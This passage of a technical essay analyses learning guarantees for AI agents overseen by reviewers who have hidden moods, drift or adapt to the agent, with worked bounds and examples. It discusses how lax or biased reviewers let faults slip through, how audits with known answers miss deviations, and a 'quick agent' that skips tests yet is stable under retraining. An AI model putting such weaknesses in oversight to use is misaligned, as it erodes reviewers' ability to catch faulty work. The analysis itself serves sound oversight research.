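The larger difficulty is that the calculation requires the catch rate in each mood and the chances of moving between moods. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) gives this as the reason why learners without a known model fall back on windows or other finite memories. Dave and colleagues instead allow an "approximate human model". It consists of a summary of the history, a rule for updating the summary, and a prediction of the person's next action. After every possible history and recommendation, the predicted probabilities must be within ε of the true ones in total variation, which for a yes-or-no response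 is just the difference in probability. Their Theorem 2 states that recommendations planned with such a model fall short of the best possible value by at most

4ε · ( r_max + Σ γᵗ · (V_max + r_max) ),

where the sum runs from t = 1 to the last step T. Here r_max is the largest reward, V_max is an upper limit on the planned value, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and T = 20, the total reward is at most 13.2 and the bound is about 696ε. The bound is vacuous unless the model's error is below 1.9 percentage points. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% of the highest possible total would require an error below 0.02 percentage points.

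The requirement covers every history, so it is much stricter than accuracy on average. A model that always predicts an 82% catch rate is right on average for the original log, but it is wrong by 32 points after a history that has made the reviewer lax, so its ε is 0.32. Dave and colleagues suggest training a neural network to predict the person's actions and checking ε on sampled responses. However, training lowers the average error over the recorded histories, while the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all histories. Theorem 2 converts an error in the model into a loss of value, but it contains no δ, so engineers would still have to prove a PAC bound on ε by other means.

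In a simulated test, the AI advised a "lazy" operator on maintaining a machine. The operator refused to do small repairs and lost motivation for one step after each major repair. Dave and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 simulated runs, using the latest observation and whether the operator had followed the last two recommendations. Over 20 steps, advice planned with this model earned a reward of 14.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for advice that ignored the operator's habits. With a reward function that favoured production over repairs, the two kinds of advice did about equally well. Modelling a person's state can therefore matter a great deal, but the researchers report no value of ε for the trained model, so it has no guarantee.

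The framework also assumes that the person and the platform receive the same observations, so the person never has information about the system that the platform lacks. Dave and colleagues justify this by the platform's ability to gather large quantities of data. The assumption is a problem for oversight, because part of the reason for having an overseer is that they may know things that aren't in the platform's data. Suppose the reviewer sends back a sound-looking change because a colleague has mentioned that another team relies on the old behaviour. A platform that makes this assumption can only attribute the rejection to the reviewer's mood, when it should lower its estimate of the change's quality.

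### Grades for whole episodes

An overseer who grades can look back over a whole episode before giving a score. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, model a person who gives each episode τ one of K grades, from 0 to K − 1, with probability

P(grade = i) = e^(wᵢ·φ(τ)) / Σ e^(wⱼ·φ(τ)).

The vector φ(τ) lists features of the episode, which the engineers must know. These could include the number of faults or whether the worst one came last, so the grade can depend on the order of events. The learner must estimate the weights w. After each episode, it chooses the policy with the highest plausible expected grade. Elahi and colleagues assume that the engineers already know the transition probabilities, and prove that the learner's total regret over N episodes grows roughly as √N, so its average regret per episode falls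 towards zero.

As written, the theorem can never apply, because it requires a certain matrix, built from the features of the episodes seen so far, to have no zero eigenvalue. Adding the same vector to all the weights changes none of the grade probabilities, so no data can determine that part of the weights, and the matrix always has a zero eigenvalue. Requiring the weights to sum to zero removes the redundancy without affecting any prediction. Even then the constants are enormous, because the bound contains the factor e^(8B), where B limits the size of the weights. With five grades, ten features, B = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until after more than 2 × 10¹⁵ episodes. Elahi and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals are too wide for practice. In their simulations they use narrower ones and search only for Markovian policies, although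 the best policy for such a grader may depend on the history.

In this model, each grade depends only on the episode being graded. If each coding session is an episode, the model still holds if a reviewer loses patience during a session and lets that affect its grade. But a reviewer who grades the afternoon's session more harshly because the morning's was excellent breaks the assumption. In the Indian experiment, one loan file similarly influenced how officers judged the next.

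Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, allow feedback during the episode as well as at the end. The person has internal states, such as amusement or frustration, that the learner never sees. These states can depend on the entire episode so far and need not be Markovian. Treating every history as a separate state would require a number of samples of order (SA)^Ω(H), meaning exponential in the episode's length H. With S = 10 observed states, A = 2 actions and H = 20 steps, there are about 10²⁶ histories. Their algorithms need a number of samples of order

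( poly(H, S, A) + p² · d_E · d_C ) / ε²,

where p is the number of times per episode that the person gives feedback, and d_E and d_C measure how rich a set of reward functions the engineers consider possible.

The saving comes from estimating how the task behaves from ordinary states and actions, so that only the model of the person depends on the history. If the engineers allow the reward to be any function of the history, d_E is as large as the number of histories and the saving disappears. This approach also requires the observed states to follow Markovian transition probabilities. That assumption is reasonable for a grader whose mood affects only the grades, but it fails when the reviewer acts as a gate, because the reviewer's mood then affects whether a fault enters the program.

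### The combination lock

Learning can take exponentially many episodes even if there are only two hidden states. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, explain the standard example. A system starts in a good state and stays there only if the agent takes one particular action at each step. Any other action moves it to a bad state for the rest of the episode. The two states look identical until the end, when the agent receives a reward of 1 if the system is still in the good state.

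With two actions and 20 steps, the agent has to get 19 choices right, and there are 524,288 possible sequences. A failed attempt rules out only the sequence the agent tried, so the agent needs about 262,000 episodes for an even chance of success. With five actions, it would need about 10¹³ episodes.

A combination lock, as an overseer, would be a reviewer who keeps trusting the agent only if it makes one exact sequence of submissions, and who gives no sign when that trust is lost. Such a reviewer is unlikely, but a guarantee for every possible overseer with a hidden state would have to cover this one, so any practical guarantee must include an assumption that excludes it. The lock also shows that the difficulty of learning with a long window is not just a weakness of the method. The agent knows its own past actions, which determine the hidden state, so *Provable Reinforcement Learning with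 a Short-Term Memory* uses a lock of m steps as a hard case for learners with a window of that length.

Feedback along the way can make the problem much easier. In a version by Kausik and colleagues, the lock clicks after each digit if the whole combination so far is correct. If the clicks are reliable, the agent can find the digits one by one, with at most 100 attempts for 20 digits with five options each. In a lock from *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023), the agent gets a noisy signal of the hidden state only if it chooses a special action. An agent that never chooses that action has to guess the whole sequence.

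### Could a person meet the conditions?

Liu and colleagues turn this idea into a general condition. They use a table that gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. The observations are "weakly revealing" if different mixtures of hidden states always produce different probabilities of observations. The table's smallest singular value, α, measures how different these probabilities are. If α is above zero, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best from a number of episodes polynomial in 1/α, 1/ε, the length of an episode and the numbers of states, actions and observations. They also prove that some dependence on 1/α is unavoidable.

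For the reviewer with two moods, the observation is the decision to approve a change or send it back. For a change that the engineers know is faulty, an alert reviewer sends it back 90% of the time and a lax one 50%, which gives α = 0.37. A more careful agent makes fewer faulty changes, so its reviewer's attention is harder to measure. If 0.5% of changes are faulty and the engineers don't know which, the reviewer sends back 0.45% of changes when alert and 0.25% when lax, and α is about 0.0014. Telling these rates apart would take several thousand changes, and the mood may not last that long. If all changes are sound and the reviewer approves them in either mood, α is zero.

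Sometimes identifying the hidden state takes a run of m responses rather than one. Liu and colleagues cover this case too, but the number of samples their algorithm needs grows as a power of Aᵐ, and they prove that any algorithm needs on the order of Aᵐ⁻¹ samples in the worst case. With five kinds of submission and a mood that can be identified only from ten responses, Aᵐ⁻¹ is about two million. Their algorithm is also impractical to run, since planning in a POMDP is computationally intractable in general, even with a known model. It explores by assuming the most favourable model that still fits the data, so it could treat a human reviewer as vigilant when they are not, until enough faults had slipped through to disprove that assumption.

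Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, replace the hidden mood with a finite automaton, a machine that reads the history one step at a time and keeps only one of n states. The next outcome depends on the automaton's state and the current action. They prove a PAC guarantee in polynomial time, which is more than Liu and colleagues offer, but the polynomial includes three further quantities:

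- 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest chance that random actions reach a given state of the automaton within n steps.
- 1/μ, where μ measures how easily random actions reveal which of two states the automaton is in.
- 1/η, where η is the smallest non-zero probability of any observation.

Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they show that no algorithm can do without any of these.

The reviewer whose attention lasts for 20 changes fits this model. An automaton that counts the changes since the last catch needs only 21 states. But the reviewer's state just after a catch differs from the state one change later only in whether the reviewer will be alert for the twentieth change from now, provided that there is no catch before then. If random actions submit sound and faulty changes equally often, any particular sequence of events that reveals this difference is so rare that 1/μ is about 2.6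 million. The theorem's bound is polynomial in 1/μ, but 1/μ grows exponentially with the length of the memory. The feature approach avoids this problem because the engineers supply the right summary in advance.

Real people probably meet these conditions only in part. An automaton that reads the log cannot track a reviewer whose attention depends on sleep, meetings or other work, because none of these is in the log. A hidden-state model can allow for such causes, but its guarantee assumes realizability, which no one has shown for human attention or trust. Realizability here means that the person has at most a stated number of states and moves between them with fixed probabilities.

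Engineers can partly control how much the observations reveal about the reviewer's attention. They could plant known faults, which would raise α from nearly zero to 0.37 on the changes containing them, or record how long the reviewer spends on each change. But if catching a fault restores the reviewer's attention, planting faults also alters the state being measured, and the model has to include this effect.

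### What a compressed history can guarantee

Most practical systems compress the past into a small summary without knowing whether it is sufficient. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) sets out what engineers can still prove. Suppose that for every history the summary predicts the next reward to within ε and its own next value to within δ (here an error in a probability distribution, not the risk in a PAC guarantee). Then the policy planned with it falls short of the best history-dependent policy by at most

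(2 / (1 − γ)) · (ε + γδρ),

where ρ reflects how much the planned value varies between summaries. Dave and colleagues obtained their Theorem 2 from a result of this type. The bound also applies to models learned by averaging over pasts. Averaging does little harm if all the pasts that share a summary lead to nearly the same response, and in the opening example they did not.

In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) train the summary directly for reward instead of prediction. They use one adjustable rule to update the summary and another to choose actions from it. After each episode, the algorithm estimates how a small change in either rule would affect the expected total reward J, then adjusts both in the direction estimated to increase J. They prove that this estimate is correct on average even if observations and rewards depend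 on the entire episode so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared gradient of J, averaged over K episodes, is then at most of order 1/√K.

This theorem covers any kind of memory within an episode, with no limit on its length and no assumption about hidden states, but it guarantees only a small gradient, not a high value. A small gradient means that small changes to the policy would hardly improve it, which is true near the best policy but also near many poor ones. In the combination lock with two actions and 20 steps, the best policy always succeeds, while an agent that acts at random succeeds on average once in 524,288 episodes. Under a standard parametrisation, the gradient at the random policy is below 0.0001, so the agent could satisfy the theorem without having learned anything.

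In five simulated tasks, including one in which a machine's wear was hidden, the method had a higher median score than two alternatives that learn their summaries by prediction. None of the tasks included a human overseer. Kar and colleagues leave open when such training finds the best policy. The theorem also requires every episode to follow the same probabilities, so it does not cover a reviewer whose mood carries over from one session to the next. It therefore shows engineers that training will converge, but not how many faults the resulting policy will let through.

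## Guarantees for overseers who drift

If an overseer's rule changes over time, old records describe a rule that no longer applies. Keeping them biases the estimate of the current rule, but discarding them leaves few observations and makes the estimate noisy. The best number of old records to keep depends on how fast the rule changes.

### How far back to look

Suppose a user lets a coding agent run with automatic approval in 20% of sessions at first, and the rate rises linearly to 40% over 750 sessions. Each session gives one independent observation. The percentages come from Anthropic's comparison of different users, so this trend for a single user is only an illustration.

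Hoeffding's inequality still holds when independent observations have different probabilities, but it then bounds how far the observed frequency is likely to be from the average of those probabilities. That average is 30% over all 750 sessions. If the observed frequency is also 30%, the 95% interval runs from 25% to 35% and excludes the current rate of 40%.

If the engineers use only the latest n sessions, the average lags behind the current rate by half the change over that window. The rate rises by 0.2/750 per session, so the lag is about 0.000133n, and with 95% confidence the total error is at most

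√( ln(40) / (2n) ) + 0.000133n.

*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) uses the same split into a statistical error and a drift error.

| Sessions used | Statistical error (points) | Drift error (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.2 | 0.7 | 19.9 |
| 100 | 13.6 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| 296 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 11.8 |
| 750 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The total is smallest near n = 296, at about 12 points. A longer record of the same trend would not help, because the best window would still be the last 296 sessions. The smallest total grows with the cube root of the drift speed. To halve it, the engineers would need either drift one-eighth as fast or eight independent observations per session.

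They could also reduce each session's weight as it ages instead of cutting off old sessions. If the weight falls by 0.7% per session, the bound is again about 12 points. The review *Controllable AI* (2026) describes work that applies such weighting to human preference data and proves a limit on regret under drift. In the same work, standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, got worse as preferences drifted.

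Knowing the shape of the trend helps more. If engineers were sure the trend was linear, they could fit a line to all 750 sessions. This would bound the error at the latest session by about 10 points, and the bound would shrink as more sessions were recorded. But no rate can rise linearly forever, and the fitted line would overshoot once the user's habits settled.

To guarantee a policy's value, the engineers also need a limit on future drift. If the rate never changes by more than 0.000267 per session in either direction, it will stay within about 14.5 points of the current estimate for the next 100 sessions. They can put this wider interval into an interval MDP, whose worst case remains valid when a probability changes within its interval. A PAC guarantee can therefore hold despite drift, but the limit on drift has to come from outside the log, because a reviewer who changed their rule yesterday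 has left almost no evidence of the change there.

### Letting the data choose the window

Engineers seldom know the speed of the drift. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) starts with a short window and lengthens it in steps, each time comparing the estimates from the longer and shorter windows. If they differ by less than a threshold, any drift is negligible and the window can grow further. Otherwise, the method keeps the shorter window. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) proves that an algorithm that doesn't know the drift can choose a window whose error is, with high probability, within a constant factor of the bound for the best window.

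In the example, the average rate is 35% over the last 375 sessions and 30% over all 750. This 5-point gap is smaller than the shorter window's statistical error of 7 points, so a procedure of this kind might well keep the whole record. That would raise the error bound only slightly, from 12 points to 15. But the engineers would not know that the drift error was 10 points, and the usual interval of ±5 points would mislead them.

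### Variation budgets and dynamic regret

A learner that keeps updating its policy has to cope with changes throughout the run. Research on non-stationary reinforcement learning measures these changes with a variation budget, the total amount of change over the run. For transition probabilities, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

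Δ = Σₖ Σₕ max Σ | Pₖ,ₕ(s, a, s′) − Pₖ₊₁,ₕ(s, a, s′) |,

where k counts episodes, h counts steps within an episode, the maximum is over states and actions, and the last sum is over next states. A rise from 20% to 40% in one approval rate at one step uses 0.4 of the budget, because the probabilities of approval and rejection both move by 0.2. A fall back to 20% uses another 0.4.

The matching measure of performance is dynamic regret, which is the difference in value between the best policy for each episode and the policy in use, summed over all episodes. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) contrasts this with static regret, which compares the learner with one fixed policy. Suppose a reviewer accepts only short changes for 500 episodes and only long ones for the next 500, and each accepted change earns a point. An agent that always submits short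 changes earns 500 points. No policy that always submits the same kind can earn more, so the agent's static regret is zero. Its dynamic regret is 500, because switching to long changes after the first 500 episodes would have earned 1,000 points.

The simplest remedy is to forget everything and start again every W steps. Learning from scratch costs about √W per block, or T/√W over a run of T steps. Outdated data within the blocks costs up to about WΔ in total. The two costs are equal when W = (T/Δ)^(2/3), and the regret is then of order

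Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

*Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) reports that this rate, plus a √T term, is the best possible for a given variation budget. With T = 10,000 and Δ = 1, the blocks last 464 steps and the regret is of order 464. Eight times as much drift doubles the regret. If the rule instead changes abruptly a few times, regret of order √(LT) is possible, where L is one more than the number of changes. For three changes in 10,000 steps, √(LT) is 200.

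Under steady drift, Δ and the regret both grow in proportion to T. The average loss per step therefore levels off above zero, just as the error in the approval rate levelled off at 12 points.

### Restarting less wastefully

Nonaka and colleagues improve on an algorithm that restarts on a fixed schedule. At each restart, that algorithm raises its estimate of every action's value to the maximum possible, so that the agent tries every action again. Their partial restart raises each estimate only by the most that the true value could have changed under the variation budget.

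With their adaptive restart, the agent discards what it has learned and starts again when restarting has a higher expected reward than continuing. Suppose relearning takes one window of episodes and earns 20 points, the best window so far earned 80, and the current one earned 60. With ten windows left, the expected total is 600 points if the agent continues and 20 + 9 × 80 = 740 if it restarts, so it restarts. With two left, the totals are 120 for continuing and 100 for restarting, so it continues. The rule assumes that the agent can reach its best past reward again, which may be false if the reviewer has become permanently stricter. In simulations, the new kinds of restart reduced dynamic regret by 74% in one environment and 91% in another.

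Restarts also discard information that is still true. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) gives the example of a user who starts to prefer detailed answers to concise ones but still cares as much about accuracy. Its method increases uncertainty only about the kinds of output for which its recent predictions were surprisingly bad. In tests on real ratings of 21 language models by 1,500 people, with simulated shifts in preference, it scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate.

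Even a learner that forgets selectively must keep checking options it has rejected. If a reviewer has always turned down large rewrites and an agent stops submitting them, the agent will never find out if the reviewer becomes willing to accept them. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that less noisy feedback does not remove the need for these checks. It also proves that, even with noise-free rewards, a single policy that must handle every possible budget can have regret worse by a factor of order (T/A)^(1/4) than a learner that was told the budget, where T is the number of steps and A is the number of options. For two options and 10,000 steps, that factor is about 8, ignoring constants.

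MASTER, the leading general method that doesn't need to know in advance how much the overseer will drift, achieves the best possible regret rate in theory. But Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that its tests for change can't raise an alarm in runs shorter than 1.24 billion steps, or about 3,400 years at 1,000 reviewed changes a day. Its regret bound is vacuous for runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. In their simulations of abrupt changes, MASTER consistently did worse than methods that restart when a standard change-detection test raises an alarm.

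All these methods need feedback on the agent's current actions. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a user who switches preference once, at a random time. Without feedback after it acts, an agent with two options can do no better than switch halfway through, and on average it is wrong a quarter of the time. If the feedback after an error reveals the right action, the agent can limit itself to about one mistake per switch.

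### Drift away from an ideal judge

Following the overseer's current rule makes sense if the overseer is a gate, or a user whose wishes have changed. But if a code reviewer has grown lax, an agent that keeps up with the reviewer's grades will learn to meet the laxer standard.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, therefore measure how far the feedback departs from that of an ideal judge. In each of K episodes, the agent's policy and a fixed reference policy each produce a run, and M sources, such as reviewers or AI graders, say which run is better. In episode k, an ideal judge who applied the true reward would prefer the agent's run with probability pₖ*, while source m prefers it with probability pₖᵐ. The total deviation of each source must satisfy

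Σₖ | pₖᵐ − pₖ* | ≤ ω.

The deviations may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the model allows for memory as well as drift. Regret is the shortfall, summed over all episodes, in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the agent's run to the reference run.

If the agent knows the transition probabilities of the task, the algorithm's regret is at most of order

√(K/M) + ω,

leaving out logarithms and the number of features in the reward model. Take K = 10,000 episodes and M = 4 reviewers, and ignore constants. The statistical term is √2,500 = 50. If each reviewer's probabilities are off by one percentage point in every episode, then ω = 100, twice as large. With a million episodes, the statistical term is 500 and ω is 10,000. Any constant deviation makes ω proportional to K, so the bound on the average regret per episode never falls to zero.

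This deviation involves no drift, since a reviewer who is always off by one point has a variation budget of zero. A reviewer who starts out perfect, shifts by one point after the first day and stays there uses almost none of the variation budget but has nearly the same ω as the first reviewer. Windows and restarts cannot correct for either reviewer's bias, because the recent data are as biased as the old.

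### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

Shi and colleagues prove that, for some tasks and feedback, every algorithm has regret at least of order √(K/M) or ω, whichever is larger. Their argument for ω uses two possible worlds, each with two actions. In the first world, the ideal judge prefers action 1 to the reference with probability 51% and action 2 with probability 50%. In the second world, the probabilities are swapped. In both worlds the reviewers answer at random, so they deviate from the ideal judge only when the agent takes the better action, and then by one percentage point. Over 10,000 episodes, the total deviation is at most 100. The feedback looks the same in both worlds, so the agent can't tell which action is better. If each world is equally likely, it chooses the worse action half the time on average, which gives an expected regret of 50.

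Adding reviewers reduces the noise in the average answer but does not remove a deviation they share. With 400 reviewers instead of four, the statistical term falls from 50 to 5, while ω stays at 100 if they have all grown lax about the same thing. Opposite errors would partly cancel in the average, but the theorem doesn't rely on this. It assumes that the reviewers answer independently once they have seen the two runs, which is doubtful for colleagues who discuss the runs.

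Extra reviewers also don't help the agent learn the task's transition probabilities, because they all watch the same run. When these probabilities are unknown, the bound has a further term of order √(H²d³K), where H is the number of steps in a run and d is the number of features in the transition model. With H = 10, d = 5 and K = 10,000, this term alone is about 11,000, which makes the bound vacuous because the regret can never exceed 10,000.

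Ignoring the deviation can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues consider a learner that pools all the answers, treats them as unbiased and tries whatever could still be best according to its confidence set. They reduce this case to an earlier result on simpler learning problems and conclude that the regret can reach the order of ω√K, up to a maximum of K. For ω = 10 and K = 10,000 that is 1,000, whereas their own bound gives 60 with four reviewers. The learner's confidence set allows for noise but not for bias, so it may exclude the truth, and the learner can then keep choosing a bad option for a long time.

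Their algorithm gives less weight to a comparison when the reward models that still fit the data differ strongly on it. It can't identify wrong answers, but a wrong answer does the most damage on these comparisons because few other answers contradict it.

### What the deviation budget assumes

The limit ω must hold for every sequence of policies the learner might run, including ones it has never tried. This is a much stronger requirement than a small average deviation in past records. Suppose the reviewers' probabilities are off by 20 percentage points for changes with hidden vulnerabilities and exactly right for all others. If 5% of an agent's changes have such vulnerabilities, the average deviation is one percentage point, for a total of 100 over 10,000 episodes. But a learner might settle on a policy that produces these vulnerabilities every time, which would raise the total to 2,000.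 The engineers have to use the larger figure even though the reviewers' rule is the same in both cases. If the new policy also changed the rule, they would have to allow for still more.

The engineers cannot learn ω from the feedback, because nobody observes the ideal judge. In the two-world example, the reviewers' answers would look the same if both actions were equally good and the deviation were zero. Shi and colleagues therefore let the engineers supply an upper limit. The guarantee holds with this limit in place of ω unless the true ω is above it, in which case only the trivial bound of K remains. For the simpler case of known transition probabilities, they suggest a default limit of √(K/M), which is 50 in the example and too low for reviewers who are consistently off by one point.

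Guarantees are better if the overseer's deviation fades. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) assume that people learn to judge better, so that the error in their perceived preferences at step t is at most of order t^(ρ−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1. A reviewer who becomes less careful over time does not meet this assumption. When it holds, the total error after T steps is of order T^ρ, and the best possible regret is of order √T or T^ρ, whichever is larger. For T = 10,000, that is 100 when ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 when ρ = 0.75. At ρ = 1 the error need not fade, and regret grows linearly with T. Knowing how fast the error fades doesn't improve this rate, which has the same form as earlier results for errors with no set pattern.

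### Corrupted answers

Other researchers count wrong answers instead of adding up differences in probability. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) let an adversary see each answer and reverse up to C of them. A steady deviation of one percentage point over 10,000 episodes is equivalent to about 100 reversed answers on average. The actual number can be higher, so engineers would need to set C at around 130 to be nearly certain of covering it.

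Ni and Lai judge a policy by the average result in the worst share α of its runs. Leaving out the features and the shape of the preference function, their main regret terms are of order

√(K/α) + C/α.

The added error again grows in proportion to the corruption, and it grows faster when bad outcomes are given more weight. If only the worst fifth of runs counts, each reversed answer adds five times as much error, while the statistical term grows by a factor of only 2.2. Here, too, the engineers must supply a valid upper limit on C.

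Their simulations show why low regret is not evidence of a valid guarantee. Over 6,000 episodes, a method that ignored the corruption sometimes had lower regret than the robust methods because its confidence sets were smaller. Those sets contained the true reward throughout the run in eight of ten trials when 60 answers were reversed, but in none when 80 were reversed (1.3% of all answers). The robust methods' sets contained the true reward in every trial.

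*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies a fixed data set in which an attacker has altered a fraction ε of the records. Several agents act together, and the error is the sum of what each could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. If the data cover all relevant behaviour well, the error is roughly proportional to ε. If they cover only an equilibrium and the ways in which one agent could depart from it, the error is of order √ε. For ε = 1%, these terms are about 0.01 and 0.1 before constants, and more data does not reduce them.

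### Audits with known answers

To estimate a reviewer's deviation, engineers need cases where they know what the ideal judge would say. They can mix such cases into the reviewer's normal work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these cases should have clear answers and look like ordinary ones.

Engineers also need fewer questions when the answers are clear. If the ideal judge would always give the same answer, the reviewer's deviation is the error rate. A reviewer who answers 299 such questions without a mistake has an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence, provided the rate is constant. If the ideal judge would choose one option only 70% of the time, engineers would need about 18,000 answers to estimate the reviewer's probability to within one point.

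Old audit results, like any other old data, can be misleading when the overseer drifts. Suppose engineers spread 299 questions evenly over a year, and the reviewer makes no mistakes for eleven months, then gets 5% of them wrong in the last month. About 25 questions fall in that month, and the reviewer has a 28% chance of answering them all correctly. The audit would then correctly report an average error rate below 1% for the year, even though the current rate would be 5%.

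Liu and colleagues tested their criteria on 90 paid annotators who compared AI outputs. Some test questions looked like normal ones, while others contained an instruction, such as to select the first option. Annotators who got all the test questions right were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed any. The gap was larger when the test questions looked normal, since obvious ones mostly measure whether people notice tests.

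People may also adjust their effort to the audit. In Liu and colleagues' model, an annotator receives a bonus for passing. As the number of test questions grows, an annotator working well above the pass mark can relax and still almost certainly pass, so effort falls towards the mark. Adding questions therefore reduces the randomness in who passes much more slowly than it would if effort were fixed.

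The answer key can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues choose the questions an AI reward model is most certain about and suggest that experts then check them. On most of their six data sets, the model agreed with human labels on more than 90% of the tenth of cases it was most certain about, so errors could still be much larger than one percentage point.

Choosing clear cases also leaves out the doubtful ones, where people may deviate most, as the baseball umpires did. Suppose a reviewer is off by half a percentage point on the 80% of comparisons that are clear and by 10 points on the rest. An audit of clear cases would estimate ω at 50 over 10,000 episodes, when it is actually 240. Engineers could add doubtful cases and have a panel of experts decide them, but they would then be measuring deviation from the panel. If the panel and the reviewers all overlook the same kind of vulnerability, the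 audit will count the reviewers' wrong answers as correct.

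## Guarantees for overseers who adapt to the policy

If the overseer adapts to the policy, deploying a new policy can immediately make an accurate model of the overseer wrong, even if the model was learned from recent records. Research on performative reinforcement learning covers policies that change their own environment in this way.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) gives every policy π its own MDP, with transition probabilities P_π and rewards r_π. The idea comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020), which deals with predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. Let V(π′; π) be the value of policy π′ with an overseer who has adapted to π. Engineers can estimate V(π′; π) from records made under π, provided the records cover the situations that π′ leads to. But once they deploy π′ and the overseer adapts to it, the value of π′ becomes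 V(π′; π′).

### Stable and optimal policies

A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy does better with the overseer that π produces, so that V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every π′. It is performatively optimal if no other policy does better when each is evaluated with the overseer it produces, so that V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π′) for every π′.

Suppose a thorough agent tests its work and submits 80 changes a week, while a quick agent skips the tests and submits 100. Each accepted change earns a point. The reviewer comes to trust the thorough agent and accepts all its changes, but grows suspicious of the quick agent and accepts only 20% of its changes. The table shows the points per week for each combination of agent and acceptance rate.

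| | Trusting reviewer | Suspicious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough agent | 80 | 16 |
| Quick agent | 100 | 20 |

The quick agent is stable because a suspicious reviewer would accept even fewer changes a week from the thorough agent. The thorough agent is optimal because it earns 80 points with the reviewer it produces, while the quick agent earns 20. But the thorough agent isn't stable, because a model fitted to its records predicts that the quick agent would earn 100 points.

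If the engineers act on that prediction, they lose three-quarters of their points, and new data won't lead them back to the thorough agent. A model refitted to the quick agent's records correctly predicts 20 points for the quick agent but wrongly predicts 16 for the thorough one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the same problem in forecasting, where a model can predict perfectly in a world that reacts to it and still get an arbitrarily bad score.

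Mandal and colleagues give a milder example, in which the optimal policy earns at most about 6% more than the stable one. In general, the gap has no such limit. If the suspicious reviewer accepted 1% of changes, the stable policy would earn 1 point a week instead of 80.

### Retraining until nothing changes

Engineers usually respond to a changed environment by retraining. They deploy a policy, learn the new environment, compute the best policy for it and repeat. In the example, this replaces the thorough agent with the quick one and then makes no further changes.

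Retraining may also alternate between the two agents forever. Suppose the suspicious reviewer still accepts 20% of the quick agent's changes but would accept half of the thorough agent's, which is 40 a week. The engineers then switch back to the thorough agent, the reviewer relaxes, the quick agent looks better again, and the engineers return to it.

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges under two conditions. First, the overseer's response must be smooth, so that a small change in policy causes only a small change in the transition probabilities and rewards. Second, the engineers must subtract a penalty, (λ/2) · Σ d(s, a)², from the training objective, where d(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The penalty favours policies that spread their choices.

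To see how this works, let the agent be quick in a share p of weeks, and let the reviewer be suspicious with probability p. A thorough week then earns 80 − 40p points on average, and a quick week earns 100 − 80p. Without a penalty, the best reply is always to be quick if p is below one half and always to be thorough if it is above. With the penalty, the next share is

p_new = 1/2 + (10 − 20p)/λ,

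cut off at 0 and 1. For λ = 40, a thorough agent moves to a share of 0.75, then 0.375, then 0.56, and settles at one half. For λ = 10, it still swings between 0 and 1. The policy at one half is stable and earns 60 points a week, but always being thorough would earn 80.

The theorem requires

λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states and ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly the rewards and transition probabilities react to a change in d. Take two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, fixed rewards between 0 and 1, and ε_p = 0.05. Then λ must exceed about 170,000. The penalty comes to at least 2.1 million, while the total reward is at most 10, so the penalty almost entirely determines the policy. Mandal and colleagues also bound the loss relative to the performatively optimal policy. Ignoring constants, that bound is about 25,000 in this case, and it stays vacuous until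 the sensitivity falls below about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

In a simulation that resembles human oversight, one agent chooses the direction of travel on a grid, and simulated followers can override it for a small penalty. With λ = 1, retraining did not converge when the followers reacted very sharply to small differences in value. When they reacted less sharply, it converged only if λ was large enough.

With finite data, retraining comes within a chosen distance of the stable policy with probability at least 1 − δ, provided each round has enough samples. Halving that distance takes about 16 times as many samples. Each deployed policy must also visit often enough every situation that the next one will rely on. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic, 2024) extends the approach to problems with too many states to list. Both results are PAC guarantees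 of closeness to a stable policy, and that policy could be the quick agent.

### Counting the policy's own effect

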